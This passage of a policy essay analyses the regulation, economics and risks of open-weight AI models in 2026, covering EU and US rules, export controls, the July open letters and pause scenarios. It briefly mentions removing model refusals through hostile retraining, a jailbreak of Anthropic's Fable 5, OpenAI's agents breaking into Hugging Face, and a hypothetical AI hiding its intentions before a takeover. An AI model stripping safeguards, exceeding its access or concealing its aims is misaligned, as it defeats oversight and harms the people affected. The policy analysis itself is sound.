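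The guidelines treat people who modify a model as providers of a new model only if they change it significantly, and suggest a threshold of one third of the original training computation. For K3, by the estimate above, that is 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The 300 million tokens of hostile training in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations on K3, roughly 1/33,000 of the threshold. Somebody could therefore remove K3's refusals and publish the result without taking on any of a provider's duties.

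This limit protects hobbyists and small companies from rules they could not follow, and most of them do nothing dangerous. But it means that only the original developer has a duty to consider tampering. Before releasing K3, Moonshot would have to consider how others might tamper with it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Özcan and colleagues worried that the EU might scrutinise closed models strictly and open models of similar ability very little. The Act mostly avoids this by requiring safety tests for models above the threshold, whether open or closed, and not for those below it. The more serious gap is between models the Commission has identified as dangerous and those it has not yet examined.

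### Recalling a model that people have already copied

The Commission can demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised this power in connection with specific incidents.

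A recall would work well for a closed model. OpenAI, for example, could block European customers the same day, and the Commission could check that it had done so. A recall of K3 could end downloads from Moonshot's page and sales by European hosts, but it would not remove private copies. For an open model, testing before publication is therefore much more useful than any power the Commission has afterwards.

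The Commission unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that officials prefer to talk to companies first and use formal powers only if that fails. This approach suits companies that keep control of their models. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3 two weeks after announcing it, and a slow dialogue could easily have ended after the weights were out.

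A developer can also try to stay out of the EU market altogether, as Meta did with Llama 4's licence. If the developer clearly excludes that market and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, that company counts as the provider under the guidelines. It would then have to document a model it did not train, probably without knowing what was in the training data.

### American support for open models

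The United States has no comparable law. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act.

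The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged open models and left the decision to publish with the developer. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the US government thinks the best open models have geostrategic value. Other countries will build on free models wherever they come from, and American officials would prefer that they use American ones.

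By August 2026 the US government had a voluntary review for new frontier models, but American open-weight models were reportedly exempt. Hess (2026) also reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. The EU's exemption ends when an open model becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, while the American one reportedly has no such limit.

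The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. The developer of a closed model can correct a fault that reviewers find a month after release, but an open model needs to be reviewed before release. An article in Tech Policy Press called a ban on open models a terrible idea but argued that their developers should have the same duty to reduce foreseeable risks as everyone else. The exemption may have done little harm at first, because American open models were then well behind the best closed ones.

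Washington is more divided over Chinese open models. In 2026 some officials suggested retaliating for alleged distillation with export controls and other restrictions on these models, and much of the industry campaigned against the idea. Just Security published an argument that shutting down American open-weight work would probably not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urged officials to drop export controls that don't work and pay more attention to the companies that provide access to models.

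### How export law treats published weights

Export controls let a government require permission before a company sends a sensitive technology abroad. American rules generally don't cover software and technical information already published without restrictions on sharing. Controlling such material would achieve little, because people abroad can already download it.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It left out models whose weights were public. The government never enforced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

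A developer can therefore avoid this kind of control over its model by releasing it publicly. Treating closed weights more strictly makes some sense, because they are the only weights a government can still keep from a rival. But it also gives companies a reason to publish models they might otherwise have sold under supervision.

Congress could close the gap by requiring a licence to publish dangerous weights, but such a law might violate the constitutional right to free speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that this right covers a program's source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. People don't read model weights for ideas, so the argument is weaker for weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered the question open and recommended that any licensing system include protections for speech, whatever the answer.

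### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department can do much more to control a closed model than an open one. On 12 June 2026, its order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The department's letter barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not affect the company's other models. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

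As Khawam explained, the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person. This was an unusual use of "export", since the weights stayed on Anthropic's computers and customers received only answers. Lawfare called it the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders could not check the government's evidence. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

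If a jailbreak was the concern, the order fits oddly with the rest of American policy. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2, released the next day, can remove its safeguards without a jailbreak. Fable 5 was the more capable model, so a flaw in its safeguards could have mattered more. Still, the government had the power to act on Fable 5 but not on GLM-5.2.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported on 23 June that, eleven days into the shutdown, officials were still debating how to release the two models. One security researcher told Axios that restricting American systems could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate new attacks.

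The interruption lasted about three weeks, but the lack of warning matters more to a customer abroad. A bank in Lisbon that had built its fraud checks on Fable 5 would have lost them on a Friday evening because of a letter it had no right to see or challenge. Two days after the order, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The city must have started work on it before the order, but the order is a good reason for such projects.

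An open model reduces the dependence but does not end it. If relations with China broke down, the bank would keep its copy of K3, but it would get no new versions and would have to find and repair faults itself. It would also still need chips, most of them American designs. Keeping the copy would give it time to find a replacement, which Anthropic's customers did not have.

### Chips in other countries

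Governments keep more control over models that developers have yet to train. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres elsewhere. An American rule closes this gap. Since 19 November 2026, data centres anywhere in the world have needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips if they will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Those already supplying it must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions.

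The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters, though the sender must report them.

K3 illustrates why this control point is stronger than any attempt to stop people using a published model. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations would keep about 6,000 chips busy for 90 days. Holding the finished model takes only 20. A customer who wants 6,000 chips for three months is hard for a data centre to overlook, but thousands of ordinary companies rent 20.

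The rule could lengthen the lag if Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek do much of their training on rented chips abroad. It does not restrict the use of K3 or GLM-5.3, which anyone outside China can still run. It may also encourage Chinese developers who are short of chips to publish more, so that foreign hosts can serve their customers. It applies equally to closed Chinese models, so it is a policy against China's AI industry more than one on open release.

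### China's promise of openness and control

Chinese officials promote open models more enthusiastically than American officials do. Two days after Moonshot unveiled K3, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) celebrated it as the world's largest open-source model, a label Moonshot avoids.

On 17 July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was the need to ensure "security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. For this reason, Webster disagreed with some observers who concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. China's rules on generative AI also give development and security equal weight. Webster thinks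 the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by informal pressure. Webster inferred that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials also had good reasons to allow the releases, because free models spread Chinese technology abroad and attract customers for Chinese cloud services.

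Webster thought the Communist Party was unlikely to turn against open models because dissidents might use them, though many people expect it to. Even with a private model, anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience has to go through platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. He considered a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible reason for a change of policy.

His view is consistent with the export controls on hacking technology that the Chinese government drafted in October, after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Officials have not explained how the draft would apply to published weights. Using it to block the next GLM or Kimi model would slow the spread of hacking ability more than anything a foreign government could do. It would also leave users abroad dependent on a decision in Beijing, much as Anthropic's customers depended on one in Washington, although users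 abroad could keep the models they had already downloaded.

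## The open letters of July 2026: who benefits and whether a slowdown could hold

In the last week of July 2026, American technology companies and their staff tried to influence Washington's policy on open models. Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3, reports suggested that the White House might ban Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI had admitted that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. A group of companies published a defence of open weights on 24 July. Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July, and the next day more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked for a way to slow AI development if necessary.

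### What the companies, Amodei and the employees argued

The companies' letter is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted in his first post on X. Its economic case is that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a free model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. It argues that competition between many developers and hosts then lowers prices, and that customers can keep their data private and switch suppliers.

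The signatories accept that developers can't control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in models they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to avoid "premature restrictions", and not to confuse distillation with theft.

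The companies imagined many cheap, specialised open models for everyday work, with frontier systems kept for the hardest problems. They did not propose to open every model. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Google joined within days, but Anthropic did not.

In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that open release is irrelevant to this danger because the worst model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to an army. His lesser worry was that people would misuse powerful models, or that the models would have aims of their own. He argued that open weights increase these risks, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since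 attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses.

He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". Besides his demands on chips and distillation, he wanted every sufficiently capable model to pass safety tests before release, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He said the tests would have to be global and include China.

In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", the employees wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country can easily slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the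 statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

### Where they disagree

None of the three texts calls for a ban on open weights, and their supporters overlap. OpenAI signed the companies' letter and endorsed the employees' statement. Amodei signed the employees' statement and agreed with much of the companies' letter.

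The companies argued that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, particularly in biology, where defence takes years. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* went further and said that the balance generally favours attackers. Amodei's argument is stronger for biological viruses, though the companies are more convincing about software that developers repair within days.

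They also disagree about when rules should apply. The companies want protections to follow demonstrated harm, whereas Amodei wants tests before release. This difference is large because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, accused Anthropic of supporting a de facto ban. The accusation has some merit because no existing safeguard reliably survives retraining. If testers retrain every model to remove its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, any sufficiently capable open model might fail. Amodei said testing should settle the question, but he did not say what result would be good enough.

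The disagreement over chips is mostly unstated. Amodei wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China, and the companies' letter, which Nvidia signed, does not mention China.

The companies' letter and the employees' statement conflict only if a slowdown happens. The companies want to keep "the frontier plural", with many developers near the front, but each additional developer there is another that would have to agree to slow down.

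### What each side stands to gain

Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, complained that self-interest had taken over the debate. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026), he pointed out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. University researchers like him need open models for their work. Open models threaten the very high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

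Other signatories have similar reasons. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers on which customers run open models, and many of the start-ups on the list would like to pay less for AI. OpenAI and Google mainly sell access to closed models, but the letter does not commit anyone to publish anything, so they gave up little by signing.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three companies depend on. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its cheaper Chinese rivals. But Amodei also proposed tests that would apply to Anthropic's own models, and he opposed the ban that would have protected his company most directly.

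The employees' interests are harder to judge. A slowdown that covered everyone might preserve their employers' lead, but it would also delay the products whose revenue has to pay for enormous data centres. By the evening of 28 July, the signatories included 546 employees of Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 of OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 of Google (about 2%).

### What open models save their users

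Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to measure the benefits of open models using data from the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models processed about 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue. They cost roughly a sixth as much as closed models and scored 90% as high on graduate-level science questions. Competition between hosts helps explain the low prices. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

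Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that cost more and scored worse on tests than an available open model, and calculated what customers would have saved by switching. Suppose a firm sends 100 billion tokens a month to a closed model at $6 per million when a better-scoring open model costs $1. Switching would cut its monthly bill from $600,000 to $100,000. Across the whole market, they estimated the missed savings at $24.8 billion for 2025, with other methods giving between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

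This probably overstates what customers could save. Nagle and Yue judged quality by public tests, and CAISI's private tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that public scores can make open models look better than they are. Nagle and Yue acknowledged that customers may also have good reasons to pay more, such as the cost of switching or distrust of a foreign supplier. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market. Nagle is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which signed the companies' letter.

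A less publicised figure from the same study is closer to the benefit users had actually received. If everyone who used open models had switched to closed ones, they would have lost between $350 million and $1.23 billion, at most a twentieth of the missed savings.

Price alone evidently doesn't decide which models people use. *State of AI* (2026) compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But more expensive models tend to be better, so this comparison doesn't show how a model's use would change if its price fell.

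Use of open models grew quickly in 2026. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that open models' share of business use had risen from 11% to 19% in a year, though they received 4% of the spending. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported a much higher share among customers of the web company Vercel. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reported a rise from 7.3% to 30.9% in four months among customers of the data company Databricks. The Databricks figures cover more than 10,000 organisations (*IA en entreprise*, Le Monde Informatique, 2026).

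| Source | Whose use | Open models' share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter customers, May–September 2025 | 21% |
| Kitson | Vercel customers, August 2026 | 56% |
| Menlo Ventures | Businesses, September 2026 | 19% |
| Blake | Databricks customers, November 2026 | 31% |

Each figure covers a different group of customers, and a few companies running many agents can greatly change shares measured in tokens. None of these sources covers models that people run privately.

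The small share of spending does not mean that users gain little. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gave Menlo's average prices in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. With 19% of the tokens, open models' share of spending should be

(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) = 2.47 / 59.17 ≈ 4%.

The low price is enough to explain the low share. Businesses were using about 2,900 trillion open-model tokens a month. Buying the same number at the average closed price would have cost $0.57 more per million, or about $1.7 billion more a month. The true saving must be lower, because many of those tasks would not have been worth doing at the higher price, or a cheap closed model could have done them.

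### Who keeps the gains

Customers of closed models may benefit too. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argued that open models limit what closed companies can charge even without taking many of their customers. Still, Menlo estimates that the leading closed companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, received 69% of what businesses spent on using AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier.

Hosts can sell open models without paying to train them, but they compete with other hosts selling the same models. Chip makers have fewer competitors, so they can probably keep more of the gain. Nvidia sells chips for both open and closed models, and publishes many open models itself. Hugging Face (2026) described it as the strongest contributor among the big technology companies on its site.

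Publishing a model is partly an investment for developers. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs, so developers must expect a return later. Some may get that return by charging more or no longer publishing models. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Customers had some protection because other hosts could still offer the published weights for less.

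The evidence on poorer countries consists mostly of examples. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model that runs on the phone without a signal. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Özcan and colleagues noted a surge in software contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America, but found few studies of the economic effects of open models.

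A free model also doesn't protect anyone's job, because employers can use it to replace workers just as they can a paid one. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argued that open models could reduce inequality between countries, but warned that call-centre workers and programmers in poor countries might lose work to AI.

Running a large model remains expensive. In Mozilla's survey of developers, the most commonly named obstacle was the cost of infrastructure, cited by 27%. A farmers' co-operative can use a small model on a phone but could hardly afford the server that K3 needs. Much of the benefit for poorer countries therefore comes from weaker models, which Amodei's exemption for less capable models would cover.

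Researchers are the clearest beneficiaries of published weights. Without them, outsiders could not study how hostile retraining removes safeguards, or look inside a model for hidden aims. But researchers depend on companies that may stop publishing. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that if Chinese developers stopped, Western products built on their models would keep working but gradually fall behind.

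### Free weights and concentrated power

Some people support open weights because they fear concentrated power, as well as to save money. If AI comes to do most intellectual work, whoever controls the strongest systems will need far fewer officials, engineers and soldiers. Rulers and company bosses have always depended on such people, who can resign, refuse an order or warn the public. A small group with obedient AI workers would be much harder to stop. This danger is greatest when the AI stays under control and does exactly what its owners want.

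Both sides of the July debate feared concentrated power, but in different hands. The companies worried that a few closed developers would hold it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that summer that "extreme concentration of power" was itself dangerous, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones. Amodei worried about authoritarian states, and his remedy was to keep China short of chips. That would leave a few American companies further ahead, and in his reply to the letter he proposed no check on them beyond safety tests.

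Free weights spread power less than they seem to, because the computers needed to run them remain concentrated. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. Suppose a university and a large company both download K3, which fits on a server with eight B300 chips. The university has ten such servers and can run ten copies of the model. The company has 800,000 of these chips and can run 100,000 copies. If the copies are used for research or programming, the company has 10,000 times as many as the university, and probably a better private model as well.

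The university does gain independence, though no power over the company. Nobody can cut off its access or read its requests, and it can check the model's behaviour for itself. A city government or a newspaper might need only a few copies for its work, so this independence is a real limit on other people's power over it.

Control of the software around AI models also matters. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), argued that power is moving from models to agent software, which determines what an AI system can see, remember and do. A company that keeps years of records in one supplier's closed agent software may find it hard to leave, even if many free models are available. Mozilla signed the companies' letter and has an interest in open software, but the point applies to any supplier.

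Open development is also concentrated in a few firms. According to 凤凰网, 89% of what American businesses spend on open models goes to Chinese models, and 61% goes to Moonshot's Kimi alone. Those businesses therefore depend on a handful of Chinese firms to release better versions.

To spread the power to build AI, governments would have to spread computing power too, for example by paying for public data centres. The companies' letter asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, but does not mention limiting how much the largest companies can own.

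### Would open models overtake leaders that paused?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American companies and officials feared a pause would hand the lead to China, where open models were catching up. The leading companies' position may be slightly more hopeful than a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does.

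Suppose a company values a joint pause at 3 and racing alone at 2, because the danger remains if it races. It values both sides racing at 1 and pausing alone at 0. If the chance that its rivals all pause is *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The company should pause if *p* is above one half. With these values, it mainly needs good evidence of what its rivals are doing, which the tools the employees asked for could provide. But if each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, *p* falls from 53% with six rivals to 48% with seven. Open release therefore makes a pause harder if it adds rivals close enough to the front to matter.

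A follower that keeps working will sooner or later reach the point where the leaders stopped. How long that takes is

time to catch up = lag / follower's speed,

with the speed measured against the leaders' pace before the pause. The first two lags below lie within the range that researchers have measured, and ten months allows for models the leaders have not released.

| Lag when the leaders stop | Follower keeps the leaders' old pace | Half that pace | A quarter of that pace |
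|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |

The follower would probably slow down, because it would have no new closed models to distil and no recent successes to show which ideas are worth trying. Artzi wrote that if the accusations of distillation are true, open developers depend largely on the closed companies' spending, which would stop in a pause. Going beyond the old frontier would also take more chips than catching up with it. A pause by the American companies alone might therefore gain a year or two, but not much more.

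The employees asked for a broader measure, a way to slow the whole frontier. The strongest open developers are well-known companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which train their models in large data centres. An agreement between the United States and China could bind them as well as OpenAI. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the statement, thought those two countries would be enough to begin with. Hedlin argued that the two countries would more easily agree on common rules for open models if both published advanced ones, because each would then give up something comparable.

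Even under such an agreement, people would keep the models they had already downloaded. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* argued that open models might be riskier in a slowdown, and criticised the AI 2027 forecast for leaving them out. A pause could delay better defences while people kept finding new uses for existing open models.

After Amodei published another essay on pacing in September, the software engineer Jake Gold proposed using openness to slow the race. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) asks for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Companies would then presumably earn much less from each new model and have less reason to hurry. But the law would not cover internal models, so a company could keep its best system private and use it for its own AI research. That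 would concentrate power further, and everyone would still get the dangerous models that companies released.

### Computing power as a barrier, and how published methods lower it

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argued that governments can stop frontier development without restricting open models. Today's open models are not capable enough to improve themselves repeatedly, and they can't work on their own for long enough. Companies outside the frontier also lack the computing power for the necessary experiments. The writer, who works for a company that hosts open models, supports a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced development.

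This is a good argument about the next year or two. It becomes weaker in a long pause, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Suppose automated AI research needs 100 times as much computing power as a group outside the agreement can gather. If published methods cut the requirement threefold each year, the group can start after

ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.61 / 1.10 ≈ 4.2 years.

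If researchers stopped publishing and the requirement fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the group would need 11.4 years. The figures are invented, but they show how a limit on chips becomes less effective as methods improve, which is why some supporters of a long pause also want to restrict research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it soon, has proposed an international agreement of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and track AI chips. Olmo 3, built by a non-profit, already slightly exceeds that limit. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Such a ban would probably have prevented DeepSeek from publishing R1's method.

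MIRI's researchers accept that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and make some kinds of authoritarian abuse possible, but they think racing is worse. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thought the employees' statement much too mild and doubted that security measures and oversight could contain an AI that was improving itself.

A research ban would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips. An inspector can find a large data centre, but a few people can work out a better training method in private and test it on a small model. Existing papers would also remain available. The ban could stop safety researchers, who use many of the same methods, and governments might secretly continue the research they had banned. MIRI's research ban would add little to a pause of a year or two, because limits on chips would be enough of a barrier, but it is difficult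 to see how those limits could work for ten years without a similar ban.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander had opposed OpenAI's openness in 2015. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he wrote that open weights probably could not last but that AI safety advocates should not fight them now. He argued that the public resents making sacrifices to prevent a disaster and overreacts once one has begun, so campaigners should demand early action only against dangers whose first sign would come too late for a response.

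A takeover by superintelligent AI is one of those dangers, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Crime with open models is not, because if criminals used the models to cause billions of dollars in damage, governments would ban them long before the internet collapsed. Alexander applied the same reasoning to biological terrorism. The median attack in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people outside governments killed no one. He expected AI to make these attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would cause a panic and a ban before a large one was possible.

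He also saw value in waiting. Open weights might let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms, and he thought their defenders deserved a chance to show that they could prevent serious harm.

Alexander himself raised the strongest objection, which is that biological terrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that a very large attack might become possible before anyone attempted a small one. If attempts happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings. The rates and doubling times below are invented.

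| Deadliness doubles every | Time for nine doublings | No attempt, if one happens every two years on average | No attempt, if two happen each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years | 22% | 0.2% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 69% | 22% |

Alexander replied that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which means moving from the third column to the fourth. He added that hacking alone would probably alarm governments in time. His first point helps a lot if progress is slow, but if it is fast, a 22% chance of no warning is still very high for a disaster of that size.

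An attempted attack also works as a warning only if people recognise it as one, and investigators might never learn that the attacker had used a private copy of a model.

Events since then offer only a partial test. The Hugging Face break-in, which Alexander cited, helped change opinion in the industry within days, but it involved closed models. A wave of critical software flaws in October became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. These were mainly disclosures of flaws, not disasters, so they do not refute Alexander's prediction of a panic. Washington's November export rule restricted chips but not published weights.

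A ban after a first disaster would also leave existing copies in use. Alexander's plan can still work if those copies are only slightly dangerous and the ban stops developers from publishing the next, much stronger model. It fails if the stronger model is already on thousands of private computers when the first attack happens.
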